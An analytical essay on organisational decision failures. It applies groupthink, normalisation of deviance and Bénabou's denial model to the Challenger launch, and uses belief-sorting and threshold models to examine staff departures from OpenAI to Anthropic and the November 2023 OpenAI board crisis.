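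The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), mainly to explain failures of American foreign policy such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to care more about agreeing than about assessing their options realistically. Isolation, stress and a leader who pushes for one option make this more likely. The symptoms include pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards", members who protect the group from unwelcome information.

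Much of this seems to fit the Challenger decision. Mason pressed Lund to think like a manager, nobody answered Reinartz's last question, and Reinartz kept the dispute from Aldrich. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer (1989) coded statements in the Commission's report and found that the ratio of signs of groupthink to signs against it rose in the 24 hours before launch. However, the investigators who wrote the report already knew the outcome and were looking for mistakes.

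The theory fits less well in other respects. The 34 participants worked for a customer and a contractor and were spread across three sites, so they were hardly a close-knit group. Thiokol's engineers openly opposed the launch at first, and two of them kept arguing until the managers took over. The four managers in Utah are a more plausible example of groupthink, but pressure from a customer could have led them to act the same way even if they felt no particular loyalty to one another.

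Researchers have found only partial support for the theory of groupthink more generally. In an experiment by Matie Flowers (1977), teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members already knew one another made little difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historical accounts of major political decisions and found that poor procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and external threat did not. These results support Janis's practical advice, such as asking leaders to stay impartial, more than his claim that cohesion is the main cause of groupthink.

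### Normalisation of deviance

Vaughan argues that the people involved mostly followed rules that they and their colleagues accepted, and that years of decisions had made a dangerous condition seem normal. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, worked out a cause and calculated how much damage the joint could tolerate. When the next flight returned safely, they came to expect that amount of damage and judged later damage against it.

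The warnings were also easy to misread at the time. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it. Thiokol attributed the worst field-joint damage to a record change in Florida's temperature, which would have seemed unlikely to recur soon. By 1985, damage was so common that it no longer stood out. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so its staff did not log it and no anomaly reports reached him. Even Boisjoly had accepted an argument for flying in normal conditions, which one of his charts that evening set out.

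Vaughan thought the engineers' working habits were only part of the explanation. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she adds a "culture of production" and "structural secrecy". The culture of production made schedules and costs a normal part of engineering decisions. Structural secrecy means that the division of work can keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody means to hide it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) similarly describes knowledge dispersed among separate parts of NASA.

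The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan rejects the comparison because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that the shuttle was safe. But Feynman was right that the successes were weak evidence. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 successful flights in a row.

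Vaughan's account has several weaknesses.

- It may understate the importance of power. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, made this criticism in the 1999 edition of his *Normal Accidents*. Boisjoly and Thompson did not share the managers' view of the risk, and they lost because the managers had the authority to end the discussion.
- People broke some important rules. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Commission found that it had not. Mulloy's repeated waivers are better described as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what it does in practice.
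- Normalisation is easiest to recognise after an accident. Engineers tolerate many imperfections that turn out to be harmless, so studying one disaster cannot show how often tolerating them leads to failure.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 offers some support for Vaughan. A piece of foam struck its wing during launch, and the damaged shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth. NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damaged O-rings. A similar failure 17 years later is hard to attribute to the personal faults of Mulloy or Lund, though it might also reflect continuing pressure over budgets and schedules.

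Of the three explanations, normalisation best explains why NASA was still flying with these joints in January 1986. It explains Thiokol's reversal less well, because the engineers' first recommendation, to stay within past experience, was the one that followed accepted practice. The strongest rival explanation for the reversal is that Thiokol gave in to NASA, an important customer. Kilminster refused to recommend launching until Hardy and Mulloy objected, so Thiokol would probably have held its position if they had accepted its advice.

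### Experiments on unshared information and silence

Groups can overlook information even when nobody has a reason to hide it. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best on the full set of facts, with eight good points to each rival's four. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, so the group could discover A's advantage only by pooling what its members knew. A won in 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of the others.

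Part of the reason is that a fact four people know is more likely to come up in discussion than a fact only one person knows, because any of the four can mention it. Members also arrive with a preference based on what they have read, and tend to discuss the facts that support it.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned much more of the information that all members had than of the information only one member had. Groups whose members each had only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had all of it. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared information made better decisions.

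Because researchers assign the information at random, these experiments can show that its distribution affects the decision. But most participants are strangers who meet once, with no boss in the room and little to lose if they choose badly. Employees of a firm may know whom to ask for missing facts, but they may also have reasons not to ask. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments how large the effect is in firms.

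They also explain only part of the Challenger decision. Boisjoly described the evidence he had, and Aldrich and Moore were not in the discussion. A better discussion would not have helped those two officials unless somebody had invited them or told them about it.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time they had not raised an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a troublemaker. About a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and the study relied on people's memories, so the 85% is not a reliable estimate for employees in general. The study also does not show how often the concerns were correct or would have changed a decision.

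The Thiokol engineers' silence mattered mainly after their managers had decided. About ten engineers attended the private discussion, and Boisjoly recalled that only he and Thompson had continued to object vigorously. When the call with NASA resumed, neither man said that he still disagreed. Boisjoly explained that he had already had his say and that managers were entitled to decide. His silence seems to have come more from accepting his role, and perhaps from a sense of futility, than from fear.

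### Bénabou's model of denial

In Janis's account, groups go wrong because their members want to agree. The economist Roland Bénabou shows in *Groupthink* (2013) that members without this desire may still all deny the same bad news.

His model has three main steps. First, members of a group receive news about whether their project is sound. If the news is bad, each can face it or deny it, for example by ignoring or forgetting the evidence. Second, members who face the bad news stop working on the project, while those who deny it carry on. For a while, all of them feel hope or dread about how the project will turn out. Third, the project ends, and each member's payoff depends on what everyone did.

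Denying bad news makes a member's expectations more pleasant but leads to worse decisions. Suppose a member who denies the news looks forward to a payoff of 10, while a member who faces it expects the true payoff. The true payoff is 0 if all the colleagues stop. If they all deny the news and carry on, it is −5 if carrying on does harm and 5 if the project still has some value. The table shows how much denying the news raises the payoff a member expects.

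| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on does harm | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−5) = 15 |
| Carrying on still does some good | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

If denial leaves the member 12 worse off through wasted effort and later losses, then in the harmful case it is worthwhile only when the colleagues are in denial too, because their denial makes the truth worse and so harder to face. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". The same group could therefore settle into either realism or denial.

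In the other case, the colleagues' persistence makes the truth easier to bear. If the downside of denial were 8, a member would choose denial when the colleagues were realistic, but not when they were in denial, so denial would not spread. Whether it spreads depends mainly on whether other people's mistaken persistence makes a realist worse off.

Bénabou also shows that denial tends to spread downwards in a hierarchy, because a manager's mistakes usually affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect the manager. A junior employee who cannot stop a harmful project has more to gain from believing in it.

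The shuttle meets the condition for contagious denial, because a faulty seal would mean only a delay if everyone faced the problem but could mean a disaster if managers kept launching. Contagious denial might help explain why managers at Marshall and Thiokol remained confident as the damage grew worse. It does not explain why Boisjoly and Ebeling became more alarmed, though the model allows denial to be harder for some people than for others. It also cannot explain what Aldrich and Moore believed about the dispute on the eve of the launch, because they had not heard about it and so could not have been denying it.

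Managers who made an honest mistake, by giving too much weight to 24 safe flights, would also have been overconfident. Evidence that they avoided information they could easily have obtained would suggest denial instead. The managers did not compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones, but neither did the engineers who wanted to stop the launch, so this omission was more likely an oversight than denial.

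## From OpenAI to Anthropic: how staff sort themselves by belief

Employees who disagree with their managers can leave, and if enough of them go to the same place, they change both the organisation they left and the one they join. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic. If they left because of what they believed about AI risk, their departure is an example of sorting, in which hiring, joining and leaving make an organisation's members more alike in belief.

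### Why the founders left

Amodei at first explained the split mainly by belief. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most people at the company: that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that extra computing power would not give a model good values, so safety needed separate work. He added that the group's members trusted one another.

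In later accounts, he gave more weight to distrust. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that OpenAI was coming to accept the first belief and had always talked about the second, but he had his own view of how to act on them. He wanted safety to be more than something a company says "because it helps with recruiting". In another interview, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he said he left because he no longer thought OpenAI's leaders were sincere. By June 2026 he was telling Bloomberg that disagreements about safety were "not sufficient to leave" and that dishonesty was the deciding factor, according to the transcript *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026).

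These accounts are compatible, but they come from the head of a rival company, who benefits if people distrust OpenAI. The change of emphasis might reflect that rivalry, or he might have become more willing to say what he had thought all along.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies for a Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima in 2026. They describe a long struggle over power and credit as well as safety. In 2017 Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. The next year he agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told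 Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

The Amodeis later kept Brockman off the project to build large language models. Dario complained that Altman underplayed his contributions, and was angry to be left out of plans for a meeting with Barack Obama. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. At the end of that year, Altman tried to persuade Dario to stay. Dario said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

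OpenAI's commercial direction was probably also part of the disagreement, though the group seems to have objected to the balance between commercial and public-good work rather than to selling products at all. Amodei denied to Lex Fridman that the group had objected to the commercial direction, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. But in his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, such as OpenAI, with "public-good" companies that would conduct safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. When Altman announced the departure in December 2020, he also wrote that the leavers expected to concentrate more on research and less on products.

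Distrust probably best explains why Amodei left when he did. He had disagreed with Brockman about how to handle AI since 2016 but had still worked with him for four years. His demand to report to the board suggests that more authority might have kept him, though he may have wanted that authority because he expected his colleagues to mishandle a dangerous technology. His beliefs about risk better explain why he went on to found a company devoted to safety. If he had thought AI harmless, he might still have fallen out with Altman, but he would have had little reason to start such a company.

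The evidence about the others is weaker. Several had worked closely with Amodei, so they may well have followed him out of personal loyalty rather than shared belief. Sharing his concern about risk did not always lead people to join him. Paul Christiano, who led safety research at OpenAI, left at about the same time but founded his own research group.

### Van den Steen's model of shared beliefs

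The economist Eric Van den Steen offered an explanation of such sorting in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010). People in his model disagree about which course of action will succeed. They prefer colleagues who share their beliefs because they expect those colleagues to make the right decisions, not because they value similarity for its own sake.

Suppose two labs pay the same salaries. One tests its models for months before release, and the other releases them quickly. Only one approach is right, and employees at the lab that chose it will each receive a $100,000 bonus. The table shows how an applicant who favours caution would compare the two labs.

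| Applicant's confidence that caution is right | Expected bonus at the cautious lab | Expected bonus at the fast lab | Extra salary needed to join the fast lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $55,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| 80% | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 95% | $95,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 |

Applicants who favour speed would make the opposite choice, so the two groups would sort themselves between the labs even if neither lab asked about their beliefs.

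Managers also screen applicants. Suppose a manager is hiring someone who will choose a project's approach. With the right approach, the project is worth 100 under an ordinary candidate and 130 under an exceptional one. With the wrong approach, it is worth nothing. The ordinary candidate agrees with the manager about which approach is right, and the exceptional one does not. A manager who is 80% confident expects 80 from the ordinary candidate and 26 from the exceptional one (20% of 130), and so hires the ordinary candidate. A manager who is 55% confident expects 55 and 58.5, and hires the exceptional one. Above about 57% confidence, the manager chooses the less talented candidate who agrees.

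After people join a lab, learning from the same projects makes their beliefs more alike. Suppose two colleagues at the cautious lab put the probability that caution is right at 80% and 20%, and that a project is three times as likely to succeed if caution is right. After one success, Bayes' rule raises their estimates to 92% and 43%. After two, the estimates are 97% and 69%, and the gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 28. Staff at the fast lab would have had different experiences, and could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from them.

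The model leads to several predictions.

- Beliefs will be more alike under managers with strong beliefs. Such managers screen more strictly, and applicants can tell more easily what the firm will do.
- Beliefs will be more alike in successful firms, because success confirms the views on which the firm acted.
- Sorting will matter more where decisions have larger consequences. If the bonus in the example were $1 million, an applicant with 80% confidence would need $600,000 more to join the fast lab.

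People in a sorted firm will also tend to overrate it. In the example, if everyone has 80% confidence, the staff of each lab think their lab has an 80% chance of being right, though only one lab can be. Something similar may happen in real labs. In an online discussion about whether AI companies override their employees' concerns, one participant worried that staff at many companies seemed to think their own would use power better than whichever company replaced it. They cannot all be right, though each may have good reasons for thinking so.

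In *Culture Clash*, also from 2010, Van den Steen argued that when a firm's members share beliefs, managers delegate more and monitor less, and people coordinate faster. But the firm also experiments less and collects less information, since its members see less need to test what they already agree on. This could be a serious problem for a lab that has to discover whether its own models are dangerous.

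### How well the model fits Anthropic

Anthropic meets both of the main conditions, since its leaders have strong beliefs and it has been very successful. Amodei has also spoken openly about screening. He told Lex Fridman that he would rather have 100 talented people committed to the mission than 1,000 of whom only 200 were, because the larger group would trust one another less and so need more rules and processes. Anthropic had recently grown from about 300 employees to 800 in seven or eight months, and he said it had then slowed hiring, partly to stay selective. Fortune later quoted him as saying that he can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff because the company tries to hire people it trusts. Speaking frankly to the whole company is also a plausible route for joint learning, although staff would be learning partly from his interpretation of events.

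Staff responses to job offers from Meta are also some evidence of self-sorting. Amodei said many Anthropic employees had turned down lucrative offers, some without speaking to Mark Zuckerberg, and that Anthropic had made no counter-offers. He put this down to "alignment with the mission", according to The Decoder. However, the company's annualised revenue had risen from nothing to over $4 billion in less than three years, so employees might also have stayed because they expected their shares to rise in value.

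The 2025 *State of Talent Report*, from the venture capital firm SignalFire, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. About 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. These broader figures are better evidence than a chief executive's stories, but they don't measure what employees believed. Anthropic was smaller and growing quickly, which would have attracted engineers who had no view on risk.

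### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a similar theory in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People are attracted to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations select people who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the members become more alike, and Schneider thought this could leave an organisation too inward-looking to adapt. The founder has a lasting influence because the first hires reflect the founder's goals and then help choose later hires.

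Schneider was mainly concerned with personality and values, and Van den Steen with beliefs about what will work. In Schneider's account, misfits leave because they are uncomfortable, whereas Van den Steen's misfits expect the organisation to fail, or at least to choose badly, and might leave even a pleasant workplace. Amodei's stated reasons for leaving OpenAI include some of both.

There is reasonable support for the general pattern. Schneider and colleagues (1998) compared the personality test results of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that those in the same organisation were more alike than chance would predict. This does not show how they came to be alike, since a single comparison cannot separate the effects of hiring from those of later influence.

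Jennifer Chatman (1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight accounting firms. Recruits whose values matched their firm's when they arrived adjusted faster, were more satisfied and stayed longer. Recruits who spent more time with mentors and at social events with colleagues also came to fit better, so both selection and socialisation contributed to fit.

Fit with the organisation has a fairly small effect on who leaves. Amy Kristof-Brown, Ryan Zimmerman and Erin Johnson (2005) combined earlier studies and found that fit correlated at −0.35 with intention to quit but only −0.14 with actually quitting. Many people who feel out of place stay anyway, perhaps because of pay, family or a lack of alternatives.

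Evidence about beliefs in particular is scarcer. Vyacheslav Fos, Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura used voter registration records to study executives of large American companies between 2008 and 2020. Executive teams became more politically uniform, partly because executives increasingly joined like-minded teams. Executives who differed politically from their team's majority were also more likely to leave. Party membership is only a rough parallel to beliefs about AI risk, but the study shows senior people sorting by opinion in companies whose work isn't political.

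### The departures of 2024

OpenAI lost another group of safety staff in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, both resigned in May. Leike wrote that he had for some time disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had resigned in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

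Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site, reports that 14 of about 30 safety researchers left that year. The figure appears to come from an estimate that Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave that August, so it depends on whom he regarded as working on safety.

Not everyone left in protest. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He did not claim to distrust OpenAI, and said its leaders had supported alignment research. He may still have sorted himself by belief, since he chose a company where more people shared his interest.

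An OpenAI employee in the online discussion mentioned earlier gave a similar account, saying that most colleagues who worried about extinction and left had felt sidelined or unhappy, and had not been dismissed. The employee said stress was a large factor for those who cared most. The only person the employee knew of whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs was Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the employee called the circumstances complicated. OpenAI had accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. He said that he had only shared a harmless document with outside researchers and that his warnings about security had counted against him.

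Another participant objected that making concerned people feel sidelined, and discouraging others like them from applying, amounts to filtering them out. The objection has some force, because Schneider's theory does not require anyone to plan the result. A company could lose most of its worried employees by giving their projects few resources. But the same pattern would appear if managers allocated resources by commercial value without considering anyone's beliefs.

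### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made it risky for former employees to say why they had left. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

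Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it had stopped using them.

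Such terms affect more than the people who sign them. If a respected colleague resigns over a danger but can't say so, the company loses a worried employee and the remaining staff learn very little from the resignation. The terms also distort the public record. Before 2024, outsiders heard mainly from former employees who had nothing bad to say or who were alarmed enough to risk a great deal of money.

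On 4 June 2024 a group of 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them came from OpenAI and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many risks from AI are not yet illegal to create. They asked companies for four commitments:

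- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous, which suggests that they feared consequences for speaking openly, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would have punished them. Leaving and objecting, which Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice", are not always alternatives, since former employees could put their names to a letter that their old colleagues would sign only anonymously.

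### What exit did to those who stayed

Departures can change an organisation's average belief even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 employees are seriously worried about catastrophic risk, and half of those 30 leave. The worried share falls from 30% to 18%. If the lab then doubles in size and only 10% of its new recruits are worried, the share drops to about 14%.

Growth alone could have had much the same effect. If nobody had left and the lab had doubled from 100 employees to 200 with the same kind of recruits, the worried share would have fallen to 20%. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had about 1,700 employees, 80% of whom had joined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The OpenAI employee in the online discussion said the company had roughly doubled every year, and groups of recruits from Google and Amazon had brought those companies'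 cultures with them. The employee thought selective hiring was "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to work at OpenAI. On this evidence, changes in who joined may well have altered OpenAI's staff more than the well-known resignations did.

Departures may have mattered more within the small group that handled safety. They removed experienced people who could have argued with senior managers, and probably made those who stayed more likely to leave. Will Felps and colleagues (2009) found in two large samples of employees that people were more likely to quit when their co-workers were less attached to their jobs and looking for new ones.

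A company that loses safety staff can rebuild, as OpenAI did, if its leaders want to and suitable people are still willing to join. Longterm Wiki notes that Leike joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team at about the time Amodei's group left, and the superalignment team began under him and Sutskever in 2023.

Amodei argues that his group influenced OpenAI more by leaving than it could have by staying. He thinks it is unproductive to argue with a boss who has a different vision, and better to build a successful company that others will copy. His main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 document that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. He says it gave people inside other companies "permission" to argue for something similar. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later. But it had its own safety staff at the time, and governments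 were pressing every lab for such policies before a summit in Britain that November, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's policy contributed. The argument also leaves out a likely drawback of the split, which gave OpenAI a strong competitor and therefore a reason to move faster.

No study has measured what OpenAI's staff believed before and after either group left. The claim that the departures left a less worried staff is plausible, but it rests on simple arithmetic, research on other industries and the recollections of a few people.

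### What lab employees believe about catastrophic risk

No one appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of employees at any frontier lab. The available evidence covers the labs' leaders, AI researchers in general, or small groups of specialists.

The leaders' views are the best documented. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's co-founders, including both Amodeis, among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It also quotes an OpenAI update that treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that things would go wrong. Like OpenAI's published "core belief", these statements do not show how many employees agree.

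Surveys of the wider field give different impressions depending on the question. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried researchers most mentioned existential risk. These results do not conflict, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still name misinformation as their main worry.

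The 3% figure was similar for academics and industry researchers. This is weak evidence against the idea that people who work for AI companies are generally more or less worried than others. It is of little use for judging how staff sort themselves between particular labs, because frontier labs employ only a small part of the industry and differences between them could cancel out.

Safety specialists give much higher estimates. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term risks from AI, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future, and a 30% chance that AI systems would do so by not pursuing what their deployers intended. The survey asked about employers, but nobody named DeepMind. People usually choose safety work because they are worried, so we cannot use their answers to estimate what an engineer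 on a product team thinks.

Lab employees took part in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. The 51 who replied broadly agreed on measures such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and they asked about good practice, which someone could support while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. If that is true inside labs, staff who never work with the safety team might stay unworried because they have not met the arguments.

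The OpenAI employee's account suggests another possibility, that most colleagues have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading because they care more about pay, interesting work and their families. If so, they would leave deep disagreements unsettled even without a taboo. This is one person's impression of one company, but if accurate, it would limit how much Van den Steen's model can explain. In the table above, an applicant with 55% confidence would choose the other lab for an extra $10,000, and someone with no view would take the better offer.

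## OpenAI in November 2023: the board, the staff letter and Sam Altman's return

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI without forcing it to change course. In November 2023 nearly the whole staff threatened in a letter to leave together, and a day later Sam Altman was returning to the job from which the board had dismissed him. Although 97% of employees signed the letter, their signatures are not a reliable measure of support for him, because two of the signers had supplied much of the case against him.

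### Five days in November

The decision belonged to OpenAI's non-profit board. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and it had no obligation to maximise profits. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever held three of its six seats. The other three directors, who did not work for the company, were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat.

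Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn evidence for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

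On Friday 17 November these four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to SemiAnalysis, the directors had not discussed the decision with any investor. Brockman resigned, and so did several senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor.

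Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to keep the company going without Altman. They discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, according to Lopatto's trial notes (2026). Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the merger, that the other directors were much more open to it, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

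On Saturday night many employees, including Murati, publicly posted their support for Altman. On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision because Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming platform Twitch. Late that night Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI research unit.

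The signatories of the staff letter, which appeared on Monday 20 November, told the board that it lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for every employee. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed initially, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and the letter had 747 signatures by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), said it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

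Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a settlement under which Altman would return as chief executive and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. The employees did not get everything they had demanded. D'Angelo kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained theirs. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the new board.

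### Why the threat worked

An employee who resigns in protest normally has to find another job, but Microsoft largely removed that difficulty by offering to hire everyone. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, describes a similar approach from Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The directors therefore had good reason to think that the staff would actually leave.

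The board faced other pressures too. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some investors considered writing down their holdings in OpenAI to zero, which would have made it harder to raise money. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate the board. Microsoft also influenced the settlement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two, though he described this as making suggestions.

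The effect of Microsoft's offer depended on how many of OpenAI's staff would accept it. This weakens the strongest rival explanation for Altman's return, which is that Microsoft and the investors forced it and the letter merely added to the pressure. If most employees had been content to work under Shear, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and perhaps a few dozen researchers, and the board could probably have kept control of a working company. Sutskever had expected something like this, and testified that he had not thought employees would "feel strongly either way".

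The staff's willingness to leave thus probably did make a difference. Whether it came from a shared belief in Altman is much less certain.

### Granovetter's threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 why it is risky to infer people's views from what a crowd does. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins them, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

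If the person with threshold 1 instead had a threshold of 2, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be the second. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a riot by an angry mob in one case and a lone vandal in the other.

A small change in thresholds can also have a large effect when they are not evenly spaced. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about four people end up acting, but with a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone does.

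The same reasoning applies to a letter. Suppose a company's employees fall into the following groups.

| Number of employees | Do they want the chief executive back? | They sign once this many others have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 0 |
| 150 | No opinion | 50 |
| 540 | No | 200 |

The first 50 employees sign, then another 150, then the other 540. The letter reaches 740 signatures even though most of the signatories would prefer that the chief executive not return. If one of the first 50 had been ill that day, the letter would have stopped at 49. The final count would also be 740 in a company where every employee wanted him back.

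We can learn a little more from the order of signing. About 500 names were already on OpenAI's letter when it became public, so any employee who needed 500 or fewer others to sign first could then add their name. The roughly 250 later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of their signers' opinions than the first 500. Even the early signatories had seen their colleagues' messages of support on Saturday night, so they were not acting independently. The speed of signing doesn't settle much either, because the count would rise quickly whether employees genuinely agreed with the letter or signed because they saw others signing.

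An employee could have a high threshold for signing without being a conformist, because each new signature made it more likely that OpenAI would lose its staff. Someone with no opinion about Altman might sensibly have ignored a letter with 20 names and signed one with 500, since by then the realistic alternative to his return was a company with almost no staff.

### Saying one thing and believing another

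The economist Timur Kuran gave one reason why people have thresholds in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), his book on preference falsification. He argued that people deciding what to say in public weigh how much their statement will affect the outcome, how others will treat them for it, and how uncomfortable it is to misrepresent themselves. One signature among hundreds hardly affects the outcome, so the choice to sign usually depends on the other two. As more colleagues sign, refusing becomes more conspicuous, and people with stronger private objections start to give in.

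Kuran used the theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Citizens had hidden their opposition so well that even other opponents underestimated it. If signatories at OpenAI also hid their views, we would expect some of them to have expressed different views once it became safer.

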